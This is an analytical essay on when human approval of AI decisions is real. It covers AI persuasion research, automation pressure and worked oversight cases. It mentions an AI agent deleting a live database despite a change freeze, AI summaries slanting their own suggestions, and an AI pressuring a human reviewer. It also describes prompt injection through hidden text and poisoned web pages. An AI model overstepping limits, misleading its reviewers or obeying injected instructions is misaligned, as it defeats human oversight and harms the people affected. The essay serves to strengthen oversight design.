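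Opponents can also change what the reviewer sees. A claimant might forge a payslip, or upload a letter with hidden text that instructs the AI system to describe the income as verified. A clerk who reads only the AI's summary would see nothing odd. Someone might also phone the clerk, pretend to be a senior manager and insist that a payment go out by noon, so that there is too little time to check. The clerk needs permission to hold the payment, whoever seems to be asking.

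The adviser can mislead the reviewer even when no outsider is involved. An AI's summary of its own suggestion may leave out the downside that matters most to people, or frame the suggestion as attractively as possible. Gwern Branwen attributes this point to the researcher Stuart Armstrong in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay on whether AI systems will stay in an advisory role.

To find out how exposed a setting is, an assessor can ask who gains if the reviewer says yes, and which parts of the reviewer's screen that party can write or influence. The assessor should also ask whether a refused party can easily try again.

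### How well an AI can argue

An AI can also argue for approval, whether the goal is its own or its operator's. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., June 2026) compares AI's arguments with those of skilled people. The researchers, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. They published their plans before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

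In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, and the table shows how much more each group of human persuaders shifted participants' ratings than that chat did.

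| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They still lost after coaching in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

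The AI seems to have been more persuasive because it said more. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and across all the groups the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely. Inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones, and whether participants felt their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false.

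In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. In the study by Maier and colleagues, talking to ChatGPT did not raise donations, but that chatbot mostly went along with what people already wanted, whereas this AI had instructions to raise money.

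When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, the AI's effect on policy attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable. That is reassuring about elections, but an approver only has to stay persuaded until they approve the decision.

However, the participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about policies or a £1 bonus. They weren't approving anything, and they lacked the records, colleagues and duty to check that a clerk has. The study does not show how often an AI could talk a clerk into a bad approval, but it gives a reason to doubt that expertise will be enough protection. The AI's lead over human persuaders was still 5.4 points among people who knew a lot about the issue, compared with 7.0 among those who knew little. People can resist, and AISI's *Incident Report* describes a human reviewer who refused a harmful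 change in 2026 despite pressure from an AI agent.

### Information the requester did not supply

An approver needs some information that does not come from the party asking for approval. Otherwise the requester controls both the question and the evidence, and even a careful reviewer will reach the conclusion the requester chose. Petrov had such information because the ground radar was separate from the satellites that had reported the launches.

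An assessor can test for this by crossing out everything on the reviewer's screen that the requester wrote, selected or could have edited, then asking whether what remains would give the reviewer enough evidence to refuse a bad request. In the benefits office, the assessor would cross out the AI's summary and the payslips the claimant uploaded. The employer's payroll record would stay if the clerk got it by calling a number from a public directory instead of the one on the claim form. A second AI's opinion would stay only if that AI consulted something other than the uploaded documents.

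The amount of argument also matters. A clerk with six minutes to review a request has less than ten seconds per claim if it makes 37 factual claims, and 30 seconds if it makes 12. An office could limit an AI agent to a short request in which every claim links to a record that the agent can't alter. This would also remove the agent's advantage in speed and volume, though nobody has tested such a limit on people who approve requests for a living.

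Independent checks take time, and most claimants are honest. An office that telephoned every employer would soon have a backlog. It makes sense to save these checks for large or irreversible payments and a random sample of the rest, so that a fraudster can't be sure of avoiding a check.

### The argument that advice-only AI will lose

Where rivals compete on speed, the time for such checks may disappear. Branwen argues that this will happen almost everywhere. He distinguishes a tool AI, which only provides information, from an agent AI, which acts. Holden Karnofsky had proposed that even very advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which shows routes and leaves the driver to choose. Branwen thinks that arrangement is unstable.

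He starts from the idea that users want results rather than advice, however good. A traveler wants to arrive, and a trader wants the profit from holding a share for a few microseconds. This is true of many tasks but not all. The mother in the overpayment case wants a decision from someone who can answer for it, so the human decision is part of the result she wants.

His next premise is that an agent can do whatever a tool can, because it can choose only to give advice. It should therefore perform at least as well, provided it has learned when not to act. This argument is about ability and leaves out the harm mistakes can do. A system that could delete a database but usually doesn't is riskier than one that has no access to it.

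He also argues that acting makes a system better at thinking, because an agent can choose which data to learn from and how long to spend on a problem. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, first learned to predict the moves of human players and became superhuman only after training against itself. But this premise concerns how developers train a system, not what they later allow it to do. A program that learned by playing millions of games can still suggest a move and let a person decide whether to play it.

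The premise that bears most directly on human approval concerns speed. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the gain from speeding up part of a process. If the human step takes a share *h* of the total time, and everything else becomes *k* times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (*h* + (1 − *h*) ÷ *k*)

However large *k* becomes, the overall speedup can't exceed 1 ÷ *h*. If the human step takes 10% of the cycle, the process can become at most ten times faster. In Branwen's example, a person who accounts for half the delay in a trading system limits it to twice its present speed.

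The incentive to remove the person grows as the machine improves. In a hypothetical cycle, the machine's work takes 90 seconds at first and human approval always takes 10, so approval takes up a larger share of the cycle as the machine gets faster.

| Machine's speed-up | Machine's time (seconds) | Total with approval (seconds) | Human share of the total | Gain from removing approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
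| None | 90 | 100 | 10% | 1.1 times faster |
| 10 times | 9 | 19 | 53% | 2.1 times faster |
| 100 times | 0.9 | 10.9 | 92% | 12 times faster |

At first, a company would gain little by skipping the approval. Once the machine is 100 times faster, a rival that skips it completes 12 cycles for each one completed by a company that keeps it, even though the reviewer's job hasn't changed.

By the same law, human review has less effect on total speed when the other steps can't speed up. If a drug trial takes three years, a one-week human review of its design adds less than 1% to the total time, so a rival that skipped the review would gain almost no time. An assessor should therefore measure the whole cycle, including deliveries, laboratory work and waiting for customers, before accepting that a review would make the business too slow to compete.

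Branwen's last premise is that people differ, so somebody will choose agents, and in a market or a war the rest will have to follow or lose. He accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters or of many systems failing together may slow or stop this, but he expects the pressure to remain.

### From advice to notice afterwards

Organisations usually move from advice to full automation in stages, through approval and veto, and each change seems reasonable at the time.

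| Arrangement | What the person does | Level of automation | Why the organisation moves on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Decides, with a suggestion | 4 | Staff nearly always take the suggestion |
| Approval | Clicks before anything happens | 5 | Clicking causes delay and rarely changes the outcome |
| Veto | Stops the action during a countdown | 6 | Hardly anyone uses the veto, and rivals do not wait |
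| Notice afterwards | Reads a report | 7 | Reports go unread |

The reasons in the last column all rely on how seldom people intervene, which doesn't show whether they should have. The evidence also gets worse as staff move from using advice to only vetoing. When the system only advises, an office can compare its staff's decisions with the system's suggestions. Once staff only veto, most cases pass with no human judgement on record, so managers see fewer disagreements and conclude that the system is doing well.

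Branwen describes a similar progression in "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players won by picking among the program's suggestions. From about 2007, players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, even slips of the mouse, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings in advance. The change was justified in chess because game results showed that the human was making the play worse, but an office that decides hardship claims has no comparable way to tell whether its human deciders make decisions worse.

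An assessor can detect the drift by recording the level of automation at each stage of the process on a fixed date every year and comparing the records. For each change, the assessor should ask what evidence the managers had that people's decisions no longer improved the outcome, rather than evidence that people had stopped intervening.

### Replies to the argument

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that narrow, specialised tools will win economically despite the advantages of agents. If so, a single system would control less, and its mistakes would spread less far. Specialisation also makes limits easier to set, but a specialised system can still act without a person's approval, as a spam filter does each time it removes a message.

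Liability gives firms a more direct reason to wait for human review. A firm that must pay for its system's mistakes will keep a reviewer if the reviewer prevents more loss than the delay causes. In the expected-value test for review, competition raises *R*, the cost of the review and its delay, and liability raises *L*, the loss that each correction prevents. Whether the firm keeps the reviewer depends on which grows faster. This incentive fails where the losses fall on people who can't sue, or where the damage would exceed everything the firm owns.

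Customers and laws can also require a person. Pentagon guidance treats AI-generated code as unverified and requires humans to review and approve AI-made changes to security-critical or safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The US Department of Homeland Security prohibits its staff from relying solely on AI output to arrest people or deny them government benefits. Such a rule removes the competitive penalty if it binds every rival equally. But MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that a revised directive lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including prohibited uses, if the exception is consistent with the law and government-wide policy. A mandate can also produce a decider in name only, as the word "solely" in the GDPR shows, so an assessor should check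 who can waive the rule and what the required person actually does.

### Weapons in 2026

The argument about speed is strongest in war, because the slower side may be destroyed before it can change course. The main American rule on autonomous weapons has been Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may exercise that judgment beforehand by choosing the place, time and type of target, so a person need not approve each shot. Senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive these reviews when there is an urgent military need. The directive also exempts from review some defensive systems that an operator supervises, such as those that protect a ship from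 a mass missile attack, where nobody could approve each interception in time.

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, says that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means and argues for updating the Pentagon's definitions. In June 2026, President Trump directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

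Pressure of this kind can reach the people who approve weapons as well as those who fire them. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* summarises a Pentagon memorandum on counter-drone systems that requires approval authorities to treat delay as an operational risk and to document a reason for any denial. If they don't act within 30 days, the requester notifies the defense secretary's office. The memorandum covers approval to field the systems and doesn't change the rules for using them. Some of its measures save time without weakening judgement, such as not repeating a safety review of an identical system. But if refusing takes more paperwork than approving, reviewers have a reason to approve, as Sterz and colleagues warned.

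The division meant to support careful review is small. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten military AI projects. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, and four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the division, which helps teach those principles, had filled three of its ten authorised posts. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten are too few to represent the more than 300 under way.

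A supplier can also try to set limits. In February 2026, Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, refused Hegseth's request to drop its restrictions on Claude's use in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. In March, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed it to keep Claude out of military contracts.

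The courts have split. In August, a federal court in California struck down one designation because it unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government had shown that Claude once refused to answer researchers' questions at an agency, and the Pentagon feared that lives could be lost if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority found this fear reasonable and held that the law did not require hostile intent. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny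 Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), thinks the court will probably agree.

Both sides can present their position as protecting human control. The Pentagon wants its officers to decide without a supplier's restrictions or a model that might refuse, and Anthropic wanted to keep its model out of weapons that act without a person. The rulings concern procurement law and do not settle whether a human must approve a strike. But they show that a supplier's conditions protect human control only weakly when the customer can buy elsewhere and believes it is racing an enemy.

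International rules on autonomous weapons are still some way off. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a review conference of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on these weapons and recommend whether it should be binding. The member states did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries had supported binding rules but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, and that one objection is enough to block a decision because the convention works by consensus. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which regretted the missed opportunity, wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and those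 that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest.

### Trading and cyber defence

The drift is complete in high-frequency trading, where computers buy and sell in fractions of a second. Branwen observes that no firm could put many people in the loop and stay profitable. He cites Knight Capital, an American trading firm that lost more than $400 million in August 2012 when its faulty software sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes. Staff were on the loop throughout but could not work out what was wrong quickly enough.

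The remedy in such markets is an action envelope, a set of limits that people fix in advance and within which the machine may act without asking. American rules require brokers to have automatic checks that block orders that exceed preset credit limits or look like errors. The software chooses trades within the limits people set on how much the firm may lose.

Cyber defence also needs fast action, but more of it is reversible. Suppose malicious software can spread from one laptop to a company's servers in ten minutes, and the analyst on call needs 25 minutes to understand an alert (invented figures). The time ratio is 0.4, so the analyst can't decide in time whether to stop the attack. Security software can disconnect the laptop at once, though one employee loses some working time. The analyst is still a real decider about whether to reconnect the laptop and, through the software's settings,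 about which machines it may disconnect.

Attackers will try to use those settings too. If they can make healthy servers look infected, the software will disconnect those servers and cause the disruption the attackers wanted. The company therefore needs to limit how many machines the software may disconnect before a person checks, and to list the machines it must never disconnect without a person's approval, such as those that run a hospital's ventilators.

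### When rivals can agree to slow down

Sometimes rivals would all prefer to keep a human decision, but any one that keeps it alone loses out to the others. In an invented example, two banks each choose every year whether to have a person approve large transfers. If both do, each earns 3. If neither does, fraud rises and each earns 2. If only one drops the approval, it attracts customers and earns 4 while the other earns 1. Each bank earns more by dropping the approval whatever the other does, so both drop it and earn 2 instead of 3.

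An agreement can hold if the banks expect to keep competing and can catch each other cheating. Let δ be the value that a bank puts on next year's earnings relative to this year's, and *n* the number of years before the other bank discovers a breach and drops its own approvals for good. Keeping the agreement is worth an average of 3 a year, with later years counting for less. Breaking it brings 4 until discovery and 2 afterwards. Keeping it is better if

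3 ≥ 4 × (1 − δ^*n*) + 2 × δ^*n*, which simplifies to δ^*n* ≥ ½

If a breach comes to light after one year, any δ of at least 0.5 is enough. If it takes five years, δ must be at least 0.87. Agreements to slow down therefore depend heavily on how quickly others can detect a breach. (Real banks may also need a regulator to set the rule, since competition law restricts deals between rivals.)

Stock exchanges have solved the detection problem by imposing pauses themselves. For most of the trading day, if the main American share index falls 7%, all the exchanges stop share trading for 15 minutes. No firm can gain by trading through the pause, because there is nowhere open to trade. The pause gives people some time to find out what is happening, although 15 minutes may not be enough. A payment network could do the same for banks by holding every large transfer for an hour.

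Agreements to keep a human as the decider are much harder to enforce for weapons. Whether a person approves each strike may depend on a software setting that no inspector can see from outside, and a state could change it on the first day of a war. Cheating might also win the war, and no later penalty could offset that. Rivals may find it easier to agree on things that others can observe, such as where they deploy a weapon or what kinds of target it attacks. Even then, the countries that trust each other least have the most reason to keep the faster option of striking without a person's approval.

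Criminal hackers will not sign an agreement to slow down, so a security team has to make time for human decisions by using responses it can undo and by keeping its most critical systems off any network that attackers can reach.

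## Combining the criteria into a verdict, with three worked cases

The six features affect the verdict in different ways, so an assessor shouldn't simply add up how well a setting does on each. Time, volume and verifiability determine whether a person can judge the case at all. Stakes and reversibility determine how much it matters if nobody does, and whether review can wait until after the action. Adversarial pressure can worsen any of the other five. An attacker can flood reviewers with false alarms, forge the document they would check, or empty an account before the bank recalls the payment, which makes a reversible transfer irreversible. This grouping is the reference's own, and nobody has tested it in the field.

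### The procedure

An assessor takes one decision at a time.

1. Write down the decision, the person responsible for it and the last moment at which that person can change the outcome. If an earlier filter or score has already settled the outcome, assess that step instead.
2. Divide the decision window by the time within which nearly all competent reviews finish, including any wait in a queue. A result below 1 is a failure.
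3. Multiply the number of cases by the review time and compare the result with review capacity, leaving some slack.
4. List what the person can check without relying on the adviser, and find out how many of the adviser's own errors they catch.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the cases an opponent would choose.
6. Work out what a wrong action and a wrong delay would each cost, and whether anyone could undo either in time.
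7. Find the verdict in the table.

| Can the person judge each case? | Can someone undo a mistake in time? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The person decides before anything happens |
| Yes | Yes | The person decides beforehand if the stakes are high, and may otherwise review afterwards |
| No | Yes | The machine acts within an action envelope, and people check a sample |
| No | No | People decide in advance by rule, if they can foresee the cases and show that the machine is reliable enough; otherwise nobody should take the decision this way |

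### Why strength on one feature cannot make up for failure on another

Many risk frameworks combine their criteria into one number. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, takes a base score that rises with the agent's autonomy and multiplies it by factors for reversibility, transparency and the possible effect on patients. The result determines how much validation, paperwork and monitoring the agent needs. A score is sensible for that purpose, but it can hide the fact that nobody is able to decide. If a setting scores 1 out of 10 for time and 9 for each of the other five features, the average is 7.7, which looks safe even though the reviewer doesn't have time to finish reading a case.

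A little arithmetic shows why the other marks don't help. Among the cases in which the AI is wrong, let *r* be the share that the reviewer opens, *f* the share of opened cases in which they finish the review, and *d* the share of finished reviews that expose the error. If an unfinished review catches nothing, then

share of errors caught = *r* × *f* × *d*

Volume mainly limits *r*, time limits *f* and verifiability limits *d*. A reviewer who opens every case but finishes only 10% of the reviews can't catch more than 10% of the errors, however good the checks are. Low stakes and easy reversal do not appear in the formula because they make an uncaught error less harmful but don't help anyone catch it.

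Other writers also treat the conditions as separate requirements. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), approval is little more than a formality unless the reviewer has usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, permission to step in and some way to change the result. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes the four conditions set out by Sterz and colleagues as necessary and sufficient for effective oversight. If each condition is necessary, having plenty of one does not make up for lacking another.

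The features affect one another. A tool that halves the time a check takes improves verifiability, the time ratio and the workload. The assessor should then measure all three again, because the setting may now pass on the time ratio as well. Giving a failed time ratio extra credit for a good tool would count the same improvement twice.

Small shortfalls can also add up to a large one. If the reviewer opens 80% of the faulty cases, finishes 80% of those reviews and exposes the error in 80% of them, the reviewer catches only 51% of the errors. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), from an AI laboratory at the bank Santander, addresses a similar problem in its protocol for deciding whether a company should automate a role. Automation must bring a net benefit of at least 15%. The role also gets a score from 0 to 1 for each of four long-term risks, namely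 lost know-how, lost resilience, regulatory exposure and lost public trust. Each score must be below 0.70, and their weighted average must be below 0.60. A role that scores 0.65 on all four meets each separate limit but exceeds the limit on the average.

The final check is a good idea, though the weights come from agreement among the laboratory's staff and the researchers have tried the protocol only on stylised job profiles. The protocol deals less well with the human supervisor. A role that fails the regulatory test or the final check becomes "hybrid", meaning the AI does the work and a person supervises, but none of the four risk scores measures whether that person will have time to judge a case or any way to check it.

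The protocol also raises a warning when automated steps account for at least 80% of the working time in a process, but cancels it if regulation requires a person at any other step. In the researchers' lending example, automated steps still take up exactly 80% of the time after a person starts to supervise the underwriting, yet the warning disappears. If that underwriter signs without reading, the underwriter is the decider in name only, and the protocol no longer warns the bank.

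### A published rule for assigning levels

Ghanem combines five of the features into a rule that sets the highest level of automation a software security action may have, on a scale from L0 to L4. In the table, a dash means the rule sets no condition.

| Highest level allowed | Stakes | Reversibility | Time | Verifiability | Adversarial pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4: the machine acts, and people hear about it later or never | Low | High | – | High | Low |
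| L3: the machine acts within an action envelope, and a person can stop it | – | High (or high verifiability) | Too short for a review | High (or high reversibility) | – |
| L2: the machine acts once a person approves | High (or low reversibility) | Low (or high stakes) | Long enough for an informed review | – | – |
| L1: the machine advises, and a person decides and acts | High (or high adversarial pressure) | – | – | Low | High (or high stakes) |
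| L0: a person does the task | – | – | – | – | – |

An action that meets every condition for L4 except one may also have L3. People decide some matters regardless of the features, including changing the specification or an action envelope, replacing a model, and switching off a control.

The same task can get different levels under different conditions. Software may disconnect a live server by itself (L3) if the company has tested automatic restoration, but otherwise needs a person's approval (L2). An AI may run attack code against an isolated copy of a system by itself (L3), but needs a person's approval for each target when attacking the live system.

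The rule's table has no column for volume. Ghanem counts rubber-stamping at high volume as a reason to allow more automation, and wants organisations to track the length of the queue. But someone applying the table strictly could assign L2 to each of 200 actions because there is time to review any one of them, and leave the reviewer with more than they can get through.

The rows also overlap, so an action with high stakes, low verifiability and plenty of time meets the conditions for both L2 and L1. L1 is the safer choice, because someone who can't check a recommendation shouldn't decide just by accepting or refusing it. For L3, Ghanem's definition is a better guide than the row. The definition includes only reversible actions with limited consequences, while the row would let a machine take an irreversible action if it is urgent and verifiability is high.

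Ghanem leaves the thresholds for "high" and "low" to the person in the organisation who answers for the system, and acknowledges that this makes organisations hard to compare. One company could put an action at L4 and another could put the same action at L2, and both would be following the rule. The rule covers only software security. Ghanem says that physical systems need separate treatment, because people often can't undo what those systems do.

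### Letting an agent earn its autonomy

Guidance on AI agents often recommends instead that people make decisions at set points, which an organisation chooses according to each action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. The organisation relaxes the approval requirements as the agent proves reliable. Singapore's government, for example, asks organisations to define checkpoints for human approval, and names four triggers: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits the user has set.

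Nobody can approve every step of a long task, and both approaches allow for this. Both also give great weight to reversibility. They differ most on what a good record can justify. Under Ghanem's rule, an irreversible deletion with high stakes needs approval however well the agent has done so far. Under earned autonomy, an organisation might drop that approval after enough successful deletions. If an agent has deleted 1,000 files without a mistake, its error rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent making ten deletions a day would make an irreversible mistake about once a month. A good record is a much better reason to relax approval for actions that someone can reverse.

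Earned autonomy also starts from the danger of the action, so it can send a dangerous action to a person who can't judge it. Under Ghanem's rule, the decision at least depends on whether there is time for an informed review and whether an independent check exists. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds the limit on volume that both approaches need. It lets automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions and sends irreversible, high-impact, unfamiliar or uncertain ones to people. If reviewers still can't keep up, the system must slow down, pause its less important agents or get more reviewers.

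No field trial has shown that any of these approaches improves decisions. An assessor can use them to find weaknesses in a setting, but following one is not evidence that a person really decides. The three cases below are illustrations with invented figures.

### A hospital ethics committee

A woman has been unconscious on a ventilator for three weeks after a cardiac arrest. An AI system reads her scans and records, estimates a 2% chance that she will regain consciousness, and recommends ending life support. The hospital leaves the decision to a six-member ethics committee, which has four days to make it.

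The committee needs two of the four days allowed, mainly because a second neurologist has to examine the patient and the members want to speak to her family. The time ratio is therefore 2. The hospital set the limit, so it can allow more time if the members disagree.

Two such cases arrive each month. Each takes five hours from each of six members, or 30 hours in total, so the committee needs 60 of the 90 hours the hospital sets aside. Hospitals largely control their own caseload, as Naito notes, so the load is unlikely to exceed the committee's capacity quickly.

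Verifiability is harder to satisfy. The members can compare the AI's summary with the scans, ask for a second examination, and find out from relatives or written instructions what the patient wanted. The 2% figure is difficult to check, and the system's past results could mislead them. Suppose it learned from 100 earlier patients with similar scans. Doctors withdrew treatment from 90, who all died, and continued it for ten, of whom two woke up. The system reports 2%, but 20% of the patients whose treatment continued woke up. The right figure for this woman is probably between the two, because doctors are likely to have continued treatment for the more promising patients.

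An audit would not reveal this problem, because the 90 deaths appear to confirm the predictions. The second neurologist may share the error after years of seeing the same pattern. The committee should therefore ask how many of the earlier patients died after doctors withdrew treatment, and treat the 2% as a rough guide.

No outside test exists for weighing a small chance of recovery against the patient's wishes and possible suffering, so the members have to do it themselves and be able to give their reasons without pointing to the recommendation. Being in a group can make it easier to avoid this weighing. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) tested a template for documenting oversight on four uses of AI, and the hiring example revealed a risk that two official overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. With six members the risk is probably greater, so each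 should state a view and a reason.

The members may also want to question the AI system at length, for example about how its estimate would change if one scan were wrong. Chiodo and colleagues prefer repeated exchange to a single approval at the end, because it gives people more influence and shows them more of how the machine reached its answer. But they warn that it also makes it harder to tell afterwards which human or machine contribution settled the outcome. A short written record of each member's reasons would reduce that difficulty here.

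The committee has no enemy, but some people may gain from a particular answer. The hospital may need the bed, and a relative may expect to inherit. If an administrator insists on a decision by Friday, the assessor should find out whether there is a medical reason for the deadline.

Ending life support is irreversible, while continuing it for a week usually leaves the committee free to stop later. Waiting may still prolong suffering or continue treatment that the patient would have refused. But wrongly ending life support is a much worse mistake than wrongly continuing it for a week, so the review has to come first.

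The committee can be the real decider. The case is outside the scope of Ghanem's rule, but applying the rule anyway gives both L2 and L1. L1 fits better, because the members then reach their own conclusion and use the AI's estimate as one piece of evidence. The verdict would change if the committee met for 15 minutes with five patients on the agenda. In many hospitals, ethics committees only advise, and doctors decide together with the family. The assessor would then have to examine the doctor who signs the order, who might be relying on the committee the way the committee could rely on the AI.

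### A developer with 200 approvals

A developer has 60 minutes to review 200 actions that a coding agent wants approved, which leaves 18 seconds for each. Of these actions, 190 edit files or run tests, and the developer can restore the earlier version if something goes wrong. The other ten are irreversible, such as deleting stored data, emailing customers or publishing a software package. A proper check takes 30 seconds for a reversible action and five minutes for an irreversible one.

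| Arrangement | Time the reviews need | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asks about all 200 actions | 95 + 50 = 145 minutes | Impossible in 60 minutes |
| The agent asks only about the 10 irreversible actions | 50 minutes | 10 minutes left for checking 20 of the others |

The agent can wait, so the developer has enough time to review any single action. The setting fails because there are too many actions to review. A developer who divides the hour equally spends 18 seconds on each irreversible action, 6% of the time it needs, and so is the decider in name only for the ten actions that matter most. If the agent asks only about those ten, the developer has five minutes for each and can judge them.

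Five minutes is enough only if the developer can check something that the agent didn't write. Before a deletion, they can look up the date of the last backup and count the records that would disappear. If they see only the agent's message that the data is "no longer needed", more time won't help.

The new arrangement also depends on sorting the actions correctly. If the agent decides which ones are irreversible, its mistakes will remove the reviews that could have caught them. It is safer to use a fixed list that the agent can't change and to send any unlisted action to the developer.

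Ghanem describes a 2025 incident in which an agent on a coding platform deleted a live database even though its user had declared a freeze on changes. The data was restored from a platform snapshot that the agent had not taken into account. The company then separated test data from live data, improved its tools for undoing changes and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. Since the freeze failed and the snapshot worked, an assessor should ask the developer to demonstrate that it can undo the 190 ordinary actions, and should move any that fail the test to the other list.

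An attacker who hides instructions to the agent in a web page or code library could avoid the list by splitting the harm into steps that look harmless, such as having the agent switch off the backups before it changes the data. Switching off a backup is easy to reverse, but it makes later mistakes permanent. Any action that weakens a safeguard or sends data outside the company should therefore go to the developer too.

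With those changes, the developer really decides the irreversible actions and has set the limits within which the agent carries out the rest alone. In Ghanem's terms, the irreversible actions are at L2 and the rest are at L3. Ghanem predicts that, when volume is high, checking a sample of well-limited actions will catch more errors than approving every action. Nobody has tested this prediction directly. It would be wrong if, as volume rose, people approving every action still caught as many errors.

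The verdict won't last if the workload grows. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues project their risk scores one, three and five years ahead and require a new assessment by the date when the outcome would change. The developer can project the workload in the same way. At five minutes each, 12 irreversible actions fill the hour and leave no time for sampling. If the number of these actions grows by 10% a month, it will pass 12 within two months.

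### A ship under missile attack

A warship's radar detects an object 25 km away that is approaching at 300 metres per second. If it is a missile, it will hit the ship in 25,000 ÷ 300 ≈ 83 seconds. The ship's defences need the last 40 seconds to intercept it, which leaves 43 seconds for the decision. An officer needs 60 seconds to notice the alert, check it against other information, judge what the object is and give the order. The time ratio is 43 ÷ 60, or 0.72.

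Detecting the object at 30 km would give the officer exactly 60 seconds. But if two missiles arrived together and the same officer had to judge both, the ship would need to detect them at 48 km.

The officer has the full 43 seconds only if alerted as soon as the radar detects the object. Chiodo and colleagues describe a March 2018 accident in which an Uber test car, driving itself with an employee at the wheel, killed a pedestrian. The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision. It then misclassified them for 4.1 seconds, because Uber had not programmed it to recognise someone crossing outside a marked crossing. It first warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver, who had been looking down, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and later bore the criminal and civil liability.

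In the takeover experiments, drivers needed 2.72 seconds on average. An alert at the first detection might therefore have given the driver enough time, but the actual alert came too late. If the ship's system spends 15 seconds classifying the object before sending an alert, the officer has 28 seconds instead of 43.

To check the system's classification, the officer would need evidence from a source other than the radar that produced it. The aircraft's identification signal, a radio reply or another ship's sensors could provide this, but there may be time to check only one. An enemy can leave the officer less time by flying the missile low, which delays detection, or by sending decoys that demand attention.

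Holding fire may cost the lives of the ship's crew, and firing may destroy an airliner. Nobody can undo either outcome, so a review afterwards would be useless. The officer can't wait for more information, and so can't judge the case in time. A person can therefore decide only in advance, when the captain switches on an automatic defence that fires within set limits.

Whether that is acceptable depends heavily on where the ship is. Suppose the system recognises 99% of missiles and mistakes 0.1% of other approaching aircraft for missiles. If *m* is the share of approaching objects that are missiles, then the chance that an object the system would fire at really is a missile is

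0.99 × *m* ÷ (0.99 × *m* + 0.001 × (1 − *m*))

| Place | Share of approaching objects that are missiles | Chance that a target is a missile |
|---|---|---|
| War zone closed to civilian aircraft | 1 in 10 | 99% |
| Busy strait in peacetime | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |

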